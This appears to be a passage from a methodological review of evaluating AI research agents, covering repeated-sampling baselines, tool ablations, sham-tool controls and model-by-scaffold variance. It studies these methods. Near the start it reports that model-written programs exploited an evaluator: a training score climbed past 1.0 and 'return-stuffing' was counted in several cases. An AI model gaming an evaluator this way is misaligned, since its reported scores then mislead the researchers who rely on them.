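The minimal prompt's lead disappeared on new data. Smith rescored the saved programs on 53 proteins, using ordinary stretches of the human genome as controls. The best program from the full scaffold scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874, and the best one-shot draw 0.876.

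Smith used held-out scores to identify these as the best of 256 saved loop programs and the best of 197 draws. They show what each method can produce, not what a user would get. The best draw had a training score of only 0.802, so anyone choosing by training score would have passed over it. The comparison is also no longer at equal cost, because 197 draws cost far more than one run of the minimal prompt.

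Near the top of its range, the training score became a poor guide to held-out performance. In one run of the plain loop, held-out performance rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the training score climbed to 1.019. A valid AUROC can't exceed 1, so by then the program was exploiting the evaluator. Smith also counted "return-stuffing" in 13 of 61 cases from the minimal prompt and in none of 38 from the version without reconciliation. Part of the minimal prompt's advantage on the training measure may therefore come from exploiting the evaluator.

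The problem can arise without iteration. Among the draws from the full scaffold's prompt, the one with the highest training score did badly on held-out data. The more draws Smith pooled, the more likely that one was to be selected, so the expected held-out score fell. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains that, in general, ranking more attempts by an imperfect score makes it more likely that the winner's score overstates its quality. One remedy is to use one set of data for the search and another for the final choice. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that does this, with the second set hidden from both the agent and the search process.

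### Whether such agents only sample and select

Smith concludes that automated research of this kind is "sampling, selection, and remixing" of what the model learned in training. The experiment is good evidence for a narrower claim, that the full scientific-method scaffold did worse than a cheaper set of independent draws for GLM-4.7 on this problem. The gap was about 0.05, well above the smallest difference that the comparison with the pools could reliably detect (0.015 to 0.030).

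The evidence about single components is much weaker. With ten runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more between two versions. Smith estimates that typical differences between components are 0.01 to 0.04, and that the experiment had a 26 to 40 percent chance of detecting them. Removing any one part of the full scaffold raised the average score, but Smith had registered the opposite prediction, so this result is exploratory. The full scaffold's scores also varied more between runs than any other version's. Its final scores correlated at 0.89 with its starting scores, so better first drafts might have changed its rank.

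The minimal loop is the main evidence against the claim that agents only sample. It scored 0.890 after 15 iterations, and all ten runs reached at least the level expected from the best of 15 draws. The loop differs from repeated sampling mainly in showing the model its last attempt, so building on earlier work seems to have helped, at least on the training measure. However, Smith never collected one-shot draws from the minimal prompt, and a shorter prompt might simply produce better programs. The reported gains imply that the loop's runs started at about 0.774, close to the average draw in both pools. Better first drafts are therefore an unlikely explanation, but only a pool of one-shot draws from the minimal prompt could rule them out.

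The best program from every version scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on held-out data. Smith interprets this near-equality as a limit on what the model knows, but a limit in the data could also explain it. If some of the DNA sequences contain no clear motif, no program can score much higher, however well its author reasons.

Results on other problems and models are mixed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs, with two simple methods, giving each 20 dollars per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A sequential version, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat it on six. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling did at least as well as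 the specialised agent AIDE on two, and the sequential version did on six. Elaborate search added little in these tests, which agrees with Smith, but seeing earlier work often helped. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem, so any single result on those problems could be luck.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that human input improved results in two ways. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. When the researchers reformulated another problem, every method improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a larger improvement than any search method had achieved on the old formulation. A scaffold given better hints than the method it is compared with could therefore score higher at equal cost without searching or reasoning any better.

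A more direct test is to falsify or withhold the feedback, which should do no harm if an agent only samples. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) reports that replacing real experimental results with random ones made no difference to how well several older models chose experiments. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues call it an open question whether language models reliably adapt to experimental results, because recent studies conflict. They trained a separate, purpose-built network to use such results when choosing genes to test. In one example, its next batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits with data on which earlier genes had been hits, and 7 without it. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation. Smith's own data contain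 some evidence that feedback matters, since in the plain loop, detailed results for each protein improved performance by 0.038 more than a single overall score did (95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.081).

Some language-model agents seem to use the results of their earlier attempts, which repeated sampling cannot do. But using results requires less than general scientific reasoning, since a model can improve a program by fixing whatever scored worst without forming a hypothesis about why it scored badly.

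### Five scaffolds need five reruns beside them

Repeated sampling is also the right comparison when researchers add up what several scaffolds solve. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reads an agent's traces and rewrites its scaffold, while the agent itself runs on GPT-5 mini. Over thirteen sets of tasks, the rewritten scaffolds averaged 66.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for the best of eight other methods, none of which was repeated sampling at equal cost. When GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, the scaffolds failed to beat human-designed ones in most domains, so much of the gain depended on the stronger model.

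To show how much scaffolds matter, Hao and colleagues compared five published ones on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and at least one of the five solved 184. Hao and colleagues attribute the 37 extra issues to differences between the scaffolds. But the five scaffolds made five attempts at each issue between them, while the best scaffold made one, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. The comparison lacks the number of issues that the best scaffold would solve at least once in five runs.

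Reruns could account for nearly all of the difference. Suppose the best scaffold always solves 110 of the issues, solves another 74 half the time, and never solves the remaining 116. One run would then solve 147 issues on average, and at least one of five runs would solve about 182. These rates are not extreme, since two such runs would disagree on 12 percent of issues, close to the 13 percent that Liu and Han observed between reruns on hard tasks.

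At the same rates, five runs of one scaffold would have about 112 solved issues in common, but the five different scaffolds had only 52 in common. Rerunning one scaffold therefore wouldn't reproduce the whole pattern. Part of the shortfall arises because the other four scaffolds were weaker, solving between 102 and 119 issues each. The rest could arise because scaffolds solve some issues only on some runs, or because different scaffolds suit different issues. Only repeated runs of each scaffold would distinguish these causes.

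## Removing tools one at a time

Repeated sampling gives a bare model more attempts, but it can't give the model a reaction database or a spectrometer. To measure what such a tool contributes, experimenters disable it and see how far the agent's score falls. The size of the drop depends on which other tools the agent still has, and it doesn't show whether the agent had been reasoning with the tool or copying answers from it.

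### Removing, adding and averaging

Suppose an agent can have tool A, tool B, both or neither. The table gives invented scores for two such agents and the credit each tool gets under three ways of counting.

| | Tools are substitutes | Tools are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no tools | 30 | 30 |
| Score with A only | 50 | 30 |
| Score with B only | 50 | 30 |
| Score with both | 52 | 50 |
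| Credit per tool, by removing it from the pair | 2 | 20 |
| Credit per tool, by adding it to the bare model | 20 | 0 |
| Credit per tool, averaged over both orders | 11 | 10 |

Two databases that hold much the same melting points are substitutes. Removing either lowers the score by only 2 points because the agent consults the other, so someone who saw only the removals could conclude that databases hardly matter, even though together they add 22 points. A purification tool and a spectrometer that can read only pure samples are complements. Together they add 20 points, but removing either loses all 20, so adding up the two losses gives 40. Adding tools singly to the bare model has the opposite errors, since the databases appear to add 40 points in total and the laboratory instruments none.

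The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could arrive. If database A arrives first it adds 20 points, and if it arrives second it adds 2, so its value is 11. For $n$ tools, with $v(S)$ the score when the agent has the set of tools $S$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

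where $N$ is the set of all tools. The values always add up to the whole gain, 22 points for the databases and 20 for the instruments. But averaging hides the relationship between the tools: 11 and 10 are nearly the same, although dropping one database costs 2 points and dropping one instrument costs 20.

The experimenter should therefore remove a tool to find out whether a working agent can do without it, and add tools one at a time to find out which to give a bare model first. Both designs need only one run per tool plus a baseline. If tools might overlap or depend on one another, the experimenter should test all combinations and publish all the scores. The Shapley value is for dividing a total gain among tools. If each score has an independent standard error of $s$, the Shapley value for two tools also has a standard error of $s$, compared with $\sqrt{2}\,s$ for a single removal, because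 it uses all four scores.

Testing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical, since $n$ tools have $2^n$ combinations. Five tools need 32 configurations, and 29 tools need over 500 million. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. It defines $v(S)$ as the similarity between the agent's response with the tools in $S$ and its response with all of them, not as the correctness of the answer, so a tool that misled the agent could receive a high value. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to whole modules of an agent, such as planning and reflection.

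### Five components in all 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five agent components: a search tool and four sets of prompt instructions, for planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With each combination, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the right answer. The model scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five, but 0.284 with search alone. The first two columns below are calculated from Liu's scores for individual combinations.

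| Component | Gain when added to the bare model | Loss when removed from all five | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

The memory instructions helped the bare model, but the full agent did better without them. Structured reasoning looks useful in all three columns, but adding it to an agent that had only the search tool lowered the score by 0.07. Most of these figures come from a single run, and none of the 20 largest reversals is individually significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is stronger evidence that search alone does better than the full set. Over ten repetitions, search alone averaged 0.233 and the full set averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023).

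The search tool's large credit is partly an artefact. Its instructions included the command for submitting a final answer, so the 16 combinations without search also lacked the proper way to answer. When removing a tool also removes something else the agent needs, a Shapley value computed from the scores can credit the tool with the effect of both.

### Chemistry tools in 2024 and 2026

In an early comparison in chemistry, the result depended heavily on the task. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 29 tools, including a Python interpreter, a search of the PubChem compound database and neural networks that predict reactions. It compared each agent with the model alone, which amounts to removing all the tools and the ReAct loop at once.

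| Task (percent correct) | GPT-4o, bare → with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bare → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a molecule from its text code | 0 → 70 | 2 → 70 |
| Predicting a drug's side effects | 44 → 70 | 62 → 68 |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12 → 78 | 22 → 80 |
| Proposing starting materials for a synthesis | 0 → 42 | 0 → 42 |
| School and college questions (MMLU) | 80.5 → 71.0 | 76.7 → 70.0 |
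| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7 → 60.1 | 60.7 → 65.9 |
| Graduate questions (GPQA) | 40.5 → 33.8 | 52.3 → 45.9 |

Tools raised every score on these specialised tasks and lowered five of the six scores on general questions. The general question sets are small (the drop from 80.5 to 71.0 is about seven questions out of 70), and both models are long out of date.

In the accompanying error analysis, a chemist classified the GPT-4o agent's failures. On the specialised tasks, over 99 percent of the 102 errors came from tools returning wrong output. The agent almost always chose a suitable tool and used it correctly. A simple program that sent each task to its matching tool would probably have scored about as well, so the gain on these tasks mostly reflects the tools' accuracy. On the MMLU questions, over 90 percent of the 64 errors were reasoning errors, typically a small slip midway through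 a sound approach. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracted the model, though they did not test this separately.

Even recent models can fail at tasks when they have the right tools. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave several models the chemistry tools they needed in a plain ReAct loop. On single-step tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 90.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 70.6 percent and GLM-5.1 32.8 percent. The study didn't test the models without tools, so these scores can't show how much the tools added. The benchmark would also exaggerate the effect of removing the tools, because its builders kept a task only if a run that used the designated tool reached the reference answer.

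### Removing tools from agents that search the literature

Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Ideation*, removed tools one at a time from an agent that proposes research ideas in machine learning. Three of its tools retrieve papers. The others, such as Analyse_Gap and Reflection, make the model write out a step of its thinking. Four language models scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

| Tool removed | Novelty | Overall quality | Fall in overall quality |
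|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.74 | 6.67 | |
| Search | 6.03 | 5.99 | 0.68 |
| Analyse_Gap | 5.86 | 6.07 | 0.60 |
| Get_References | 6.34 | 6.32 | 0.35 |
| Get_Cited | 6.57 | 6.38 | 0.29 |
| Reflection | 6.49 | 6.43 | 0.24 |

The five falls in score add up to 2.16 points, but the full agent beat its bare base model, Qwen3-8B, by only 0.77 (6.67 against 5.90). Part of that gain comes from training, because Zhao and colleagues had trained the agent's weights on examples of tool use. The falls add up to more than the gain either because the tools are complements or because an agent trained with a full set works badly when any tool is missing. We can't tell which from the removals alone.

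Analyse_Gap is the tool most relevant to the question of reasoning because it brings in no outside information. The model reads what it has already retrieved and writes down what the field has overlooked. Without this step, the novelty score fell to 5.86, about the same as the bare model's 5.90. This suggests that a prescribed reasoning step contributed something that retrieval did not. But the evidence is thin, because the ablation has no error ranges and the step also adds text and computation that a control would have to match. Zhao and colleagues also compared their agent with systems that follow fixed workflows, but those systems ran on GPT-4o without the training, so the agent's lead can't be attributed to its freedom to choose tools.

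*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. Its system answers questions from a local database of about 12 million papers, using tools for search, following citations, summarising and drawing charts. The model is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained to use those tools. With the trained weights fixed, removing the search and citation tools cut the score on a test of scientific facts and reasoning from 0.759 to 0.114. The untrained model scored only 0.165 on the same test with every tool available, so the high score depended on both the tools and the training.

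SciLENS has no result for the untrained model without tools, so the tools' effect on that model is unknown. A score of 0.10 without tools would mean they helped a little, while a score of 0.30 would mean they did harm.

The collapse may also exaggerate the value of the retrieved evidence. On PubMedQA, where the answer to each question is yes, no or maybe, removing retrieval cut the score from 77.5 to 11.1 percent, while random guessing would score about a third. Unless the scoring required more than the right choice, many runs must have ended without a usable answer, which could easily happen with a model trained to search dozens of times before responding. Removing the chart tools had a narrower effect. It cut the score on a test of structural synthesis from 0.761 to 0.522 and left most other scores within a few points. The drop on that test is unsurprising because its judge grades the chart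 the agent produces.

### Newer ablations in biology and medicine

Written instructions can matter as much as software. The agent in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) answers bioinformatics questions from the BixBench benchmark using 78 "skills", which are stored instructions for particular analyses. It scored 79.0 percent with all of them, 60.0 percent without the 48 specific to bioinformatics, and 42.4 percent without any. Without the skills, the model had to reconstruct the procedures from its own knowledge, so much of the score depended on knowledge that people had written down for it. The score fell by 19 points without the specialised skills and by about 18 more without the general ones, but removing the general skills first could have given a different split.

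Clinical tools have had smaller effects. *HeartAgent* (2026) reports ablations of a cardiology agent with three base models. Removing web access reduced the accuracy of the agent's top three diagnoses by an average of 3.6 percent in relative terms (from 60.0 to 57.6 with Llama-3.3-70B), and removing the curated knowledge base reduced it by 9.5 percent. The quality of the explanations fell about twice as much, by 8.9 and 18.4 percent, so measuring only the diagnoses would have understated how much the agent relied on both sources.

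In *BioHarness* (2026), which answers biomedical questions, the score was 69.0 without the component that ranks retrieved evidence and 69.3 without both that component and a second one. The 0.3 difference could be noise, but the loss from removing two components together need not equal the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

Removing a tool also matters only if the agent would have called it. On the hardest questions in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, GLM-5.1 used no tools in 65 percent of its answers and DeepSeek-V4 in 62 percent. If a tool adds 12 points on the tasks where an agent uses it, but the agent uses it on only a third of tasks, removing it will lower the overall score by about 4 points. Studies should therefore report how often the agent called the tool.

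### Separating reasoning from lookup

All these results measure how much an agent depends on its tools. A chemist also identifies compounds less well without a spectrometer, even though the chemist does the reasoning. We would expect a large drop both from an agent that copies its answers out of a database and from one that plans measurements and interprets them well. Three controls help distinguish these agents by changing what the tool returns or who decides when to call it.

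A sham tool has the same name, description and output format as the real one but returns nothing useful. If the agent does just as well with the sham, the gain came from something other than the tool's content, such as an extra step in which the model writes out its reasoning. Medical trials use placebos for the same purpose, and researchers have recently applied the idea to prompts. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) recommends meaningless text of equal length as a default control for any added instructions. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a placebo for programs that repair their own code, which keeps the task and layout fixed and replaces only the facts about the error with text that has no content.

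A sham can itself do harm. One that returns records for the wrong compound, for example, may mislead the agent and make the real tool look better than it is. The pilot version of the placebo in *Form, Not Content?* damaged the task and had to be amended. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem with several controls. Its agents predict the result of each candidate action before choosing one. One control replaces each prediction with a neutral sentence of the same length. Another shuffles the predictions among the candidates, so that each is plausible but belongs to a different action.

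Sham tools also show how much performance a model loses just from having a tool. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated the losses due to the prompt format and the tool-calling procedure from the gain due to running the tool. On problems containing distracting material, the gain often didn't make up for the losses. That could explain a result like ChemToolAgent's on general questions, where the tools had little to offer.

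The next control leaves the tool working but deletes the answers from its database. The agent can still look up related facts and combine them. If it can no longer look up a compound's melting point but still estimates it from similar compounds, it is doing more than lookup. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement* includes a version of this control. The agent learns whether an action succeeded and what it changed, but sees "contents not shown" in place of any list of newly visible objects.

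Deletion has to be thorough, especially for agents that search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that give helpful context for the question, and pages that state the answer. Blocking only the pages that state the answer leaves the agent with hints that narrow the search.

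A fixed script keeps the tool and its database intact, but a program chooses the calls and the model only reads the results and answers. This tests one part of scientific reasoning, choosing experiments. In the ion task described at the start, a script could test every sample with both hydrochloric acid and potassium chromate. Together, the two results identify any of the three ions, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that an agent chooses tests well. To measure that skill, the task would need more candidates than a fixed set of feasible tests can distinguish.

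Suppose an agent scores 62 with a chemistry database and 50 without it, a gain of 12 points.

| Condition | Score | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| No database | 50 | |
| Sham database | 48 | The tool's format and procedure cost 2 points |
| Database with the answers deleted | 52 | Background facts add 4 points |
| Full database | 62 | Stored answers add 10 points |
| Full database, calls chosen by a fixed script | 61 | The model's own choice of calls is worth 1 point |

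Ten of the 12 points came from looking up recorded answers, and they will disappear on any question whose answer nobody has recorded. The other 2 points are a 4-point gain from background facts minus a 2-point loss from handling the tool. The model may have done some reasoning to use those facts, but its choice of queries contributed almost nothing. In a real study, the differences of 1 or 2 points could be random variation between runs.

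### A tool that both acts and informs

In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) split a real ablation effect in a similar way. Their agent answers questions by writing database queries in SQL. It works with a list of business terms and has a tool that translates those terms into SQL. The agent sees the real table and column names only in the translated queries, so removing the translator takes away both an operation and some information. To separate the two, they replaced the translator with a read-only lookup that gives the table and column behind each term but writes no queries.

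With Gemini 3.1 Pro on 197 tasks, the agent scored 64.8 percent with the translator, 58.2 percent with neither tool and 83.1 percent with the lookup:

$$\underbrace{64.8 - 58.2}_{\text{ablation: } +6.6} \;=\; \underbrace{64.8 - 83.1}_{\text{translating: } -18.3} \;+\; \underbrace{83.1 - 58.2}_{\text{seeing the names: } +24.9}$$

The agent badly needed the names, but getting them through the translator did harm. The agent spent its effort on translations and then usually wrote the final query itself. From the ordinary ablation alone, an engineer might have concluded that the translator hardly mattered, because the effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

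In a second experiment, the same translator appeared indispensable. Khoeurn and colleagues replaced every table and column name in another 135 tasks with a meaningless code. Gemini could no longer guess the names, so its score with neither tool fell from 76.8 to 22.2 percent, and the ablation effect rose from 3.2 to 56.8 points. The lookup still beat the translator by 8.4 points, the same margin as before. It scored higher than the translator in all eight combinations of model and database, and the difference was significant in six.

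Many scientific tools have the same double role. A curve-fitting program may also print a summary of the data, and that summary could be all the agent needed. Whenever a tool reveals something the agent can't otherwise find out, the experiment should include a substitute that supplies only that information.

### Errors that distort an ablation

After a tool is removed, the prompt often still contains instructions for using it. An agent told to consult a missing database may waste steps trying, and the experimenter will then overestimate how much the database helped. Khoeurn and colleagues showed how much outdated text can hurt performance. When they renamed the tables but left some old names in the documentation, even the agent with the translator fell from 80.0 to 69.1 percent, and about half of the loss came from queries that used the outdated names.

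When a tool is removed, another source may supply the same information, as one melting-point database did for the other. That source can be the model's own memory. Gemini guessed most of the original column names unaided, and a language model may similarly remember the properties of well-known compounds. If it does, its score without the database reflects that memory, and the ablation understates how much the database would help with new compounds. Checking the remaining tool calls will reveal a substitute tool, but detecting memory requires testing the model on renamed or unpublished material.

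Removing a tool also frees part of the agent's budget and context. On the 135 tasks with their original names, Gemini read about 40,900 tokens of prompt per task with the translator and 18,000 without it. *Eta Given Delta* (2026), a study of how efficiently agents use tools, points out that changing the set of tools can change the total number of calls. A useless tool can therefore appear harmful because it used up steps. A limit on calls can also make a tool look more useful than it is. Without the translator, the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B scored 9.6 percent on the 197 tasks, but part of that low score may reflect the limit of 20 tool calls, which it reached on more than half of them. Reporting calls and tokens for every condition makes such effects visible, and a sham tool of equal length can hold the context constant.

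Too few runs are as much of a problem when removing tools as when comparing scaffolds. When Khoeurn and colleagues reran the full agent with Gemini on the 135 tasks, its total score changed by at most 2.2 points, but 19 to 20 percent of the tasks changed outcome.

Software faults can reverse a result no matter how many runs there are. Qwen3.5-27B often left off the closing bracket when it submitted a long query. The agents with a lookup wrote longer queries, so they lost 22 to 51 tasks per run to this fault, and the translator appeared to be better. After Khoeurn and colleagues made the scaffold supply the missing bracket in every condition, the lookup did better than the translator.

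## Crossing several models with several scaffolds

Qwen3.5-27B's missing brackets show how a quirk of one model can determine which version of an agent looks better. An experimenter who tests a single model can't distinguish such a quirk from a general effect of the scaffold. A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so the experimenter can see whether an effect appears in one model or across all of them.

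### A share of variance is not an effect size

The average score $y_{ms}$ of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ splits into four parts:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all combinations, $\alpha_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s average score and $\mu$, and $\beta_s$ is the same difference for scaffold $s$. These differences are the main effects of model and scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is whatever is left over, such as a scaffold's extra benefit to one model. When every combination occurs once, the variance of the scores equals the sum of the variances of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The scaffold's share of variance is the variance of $\beta$ divided by that sum.

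Readers can easily mistake a share for the size of an effect. Suppose a new scaffold adds exactly 5 points to every model's score.

| | Models far apart | Models close together |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the old scaffold | 20, 50, 80 | 50, 52, 54 |
| Scores in the new scaffold | 25, 55, 85 | 55, 57, 59 |
| Variance from the models | 600 | 2.7 |
| Variance from the scaffolds | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Scaffold's share | 1% | 70% |

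The gain is the same in both columns. The share differs only because the experimenter chose different models.

A scaffold's main effect can also be zero when changing the scaffold has a large effect on every model. If one model scores 40 with the old scaffold and 60 with the new one, and a second model scores 60 with the old and 40 with the new, each model's score moves by 20 points, but both scaffolds average 50. The scaffold's main effect then accounts for none of the variance in scores, and the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for all of it.

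The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on which total is divided. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, with one attempt per task. They first divided the variance in whether each attempt succeeded. The task accounted for 31.7 percent, the model for 2.65, the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36, and the scaffold for 0.29. The remaining 65 percent was unexplained variation between attempts. The same calculation on the nine average scores, one for each pairing of model and scaffold, gives the model about 80 percent, the interaction 11 and the scaffold 9. The choice of scaffold changed the score of the weakest model, Inkling, by up to 7.5 points and the scores of the other two by less than 2. Readers need these differences in points because neither set of shares shows them.

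### Three models and two scaffolds in eight scientific domains

Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in each of two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. Four domains mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation or a scan with an atomic force microscope. A fifth, retrosynthesis, requires it to work backwards from a target molecule to ingredients it can buy. The remaining three require hypotheses about something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule, or the layout of a resistor network. Most domains have several scopes of increasing difficulty. The ion task, for example, has three to five candidates in its smallest scope and 15 or more in its largest.

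The analysis had two stages. To estimate each model's ability separately from its performance as an agent, Ríos-García and colleagues wrote questions about the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires, with 20 to 25 reasoning questions per domain. They then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

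where $\theta_j$ is the ability, $b_i$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. In the second stage, they predicted the agents' success from these abilities, the domain and scope, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, domain and scope for 30.1, the scaffold for 1.5 and the tool descriptions for 0.1. The result did not depend much on the form of the statistical model. In all eight versions they tried, the scaffold contributed less than 4 percent even when combined with two minor factors.

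This is good evidence that, among these three models, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between these two scaffolds. But the strongest and weakest models differed by more than 5 standard units in estimated reasoning ability on the ion task, so the comparison resembles the left-hand column of the invented example. The label "reasoning ability" also calls for caution because, with only three models, any other trait that ranked them the same way, such as skill in following a format, would have explained much of the same difference in results.

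Ríos-García and colleagues go further and conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the reasoning failures they found in the traces. The 1.5 percent figure is weak support for that conclusion. Every configuration had the same tools, so the figure leaves out whatever the tools contributed. Both scaffolds were also simple loops that appended each result to a growing history, and they differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool call in one stream of text, which the scaffold has to parse. In structured tool calling, the provider's interface extracts the tool's name and arguments. Neither scaffold had a separate planner, a managed memory or a second agent to check the work. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe minimal scaffolds, not what scaffolds can achieve in general.

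### The interaction behind the 1.5 percent

Two of the eight statistical models let the scaffold's effect vary with the domain or the scope, but none let it vary with the base model. In the published scores, the effect does vary with the base model. The averages below come from those scores and weight each of the 17 combinations of domain and scope equally.

| Percent solved, ReAct → structured tool calling | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
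|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-driven domains (6 combinations) | 48 → 37 | 2 → 3 | 8 → 14 |
| Retrosynthesis (3) | 58 → 57 | 39 → 44 | 3 → 39 |
| Procedural domains (8) | 55 → 55 | 31 → 25 | 1 → 43 |
| All 17 | 53 → 49 | 22 → 20 | 4 → 32 |

For the six scores in the bottom row, the model accounts for 77 percent of the variance, the interaction between model and scaffold for 18 percent, and the scaffold for 5 percent. The interaction would matter a great deal to a design engineer choosing a scaffold for GPT-OSS-120B, since the right choice multiplies its score by eight.

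Most of that gain looks like better use of the base model. Malformed responses, typically invalid JSON or a missing closing tag, occurred in 41 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, compared with 0.5 percent of Claude's. Ríos-García and colleagues chose not to repair them. Structured tool calling raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 42 points in the procedural domains but only 6 points in the hypothesis-driven ones. Most likely, the model could already carry out many of the procedures, but ReAct's format hindered it.

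Claude, by contrast, scored 11 points higher in ReAct than in structured tool calling in the hypothesis-driven domains. ReAct scored higher in five of the six combinations there and tied in the other. In the other domains, the two scaffolds were level. Human annotators counted 240 planning statements by Claude in ReAct and 34 in structured tool calling, so this could be a case of elicitation. The scores come without error ranges, so the pattern needs a fresh test, but it appears in the domains where we would expect an effect on reasoning.

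In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the agents much more help by starting new runs from part of the record of an earlier run and executing its tool calls again. When the task was to build a machine-learning model of a material property, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. On the tasks involving ions, molecular structures and retrosynthesis, the success rate rose only when the agent received everything except the last step or two. Late steps from a failed run lowered the success rate on the ion and molecular-structure tasks to 12 percent or less.

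A good opening evidently doesn't give an agent the judgement it needs later in these tasks. However, this experiment tests the value of hints, not of a scaffold like SHELDON, which makes the agent compare every finding with every hypothesis throughout the run.

### Planning and rating on general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* seems to contradict the 1.5 percent figure. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested each of five models with each of three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question, and registered the hypotheses in advance. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans in one call, acts in others, then rates the answer and can send the work back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the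 model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out. All roles within a run used the same base model.

The scores below are for Level 2, the harder of the two levels, and leave out runs that ended in an error.

| Percent correct | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
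| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace's main result is that Opus scored 56 percent in ReAct and 84 percent in Planner-Actor-Rater, a spread of 28 points. This excludes runs that crashed because Anthropic's service returned an error code its own software couldn't read. If crashed runs count as wrong answers, the spread is 14 points. Starace regards the larger figure as the corrected one. But the crashes occurred after the software had removed old web addresses from a long history, so they may have happened mostly on harder questions. If so, excluding them inflates the scores of the two planning scaffolds.

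The tools are a bigger problem. The plan was to give every scaffold the same ones, but ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace points out that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, and that only the two planning scaffolds can be compared cleanly. Opus's scores with those two differ by 2.5 points.

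For the two scaffolds with the same tools, shares calculated from the table attribute 86 percent of the variance to the model, 13 percent to the interaction between model and scaffold, and 1 percent to the scaffold. Adding ReAct raises the scaffold's share to 14 percent. So when the tools are equal, the scaffold's average effect on GAIA scores is small, as Ríos-García and colleagues found, but there is also an interaction that their statistical model left out. Haiku scored 27.5 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 10.8 points lower. Haiku's gap also appeared at Level 1, where it scored 48.7 percent with Planner-Actor-Rater and 23.4 percent with planner-then-executor.

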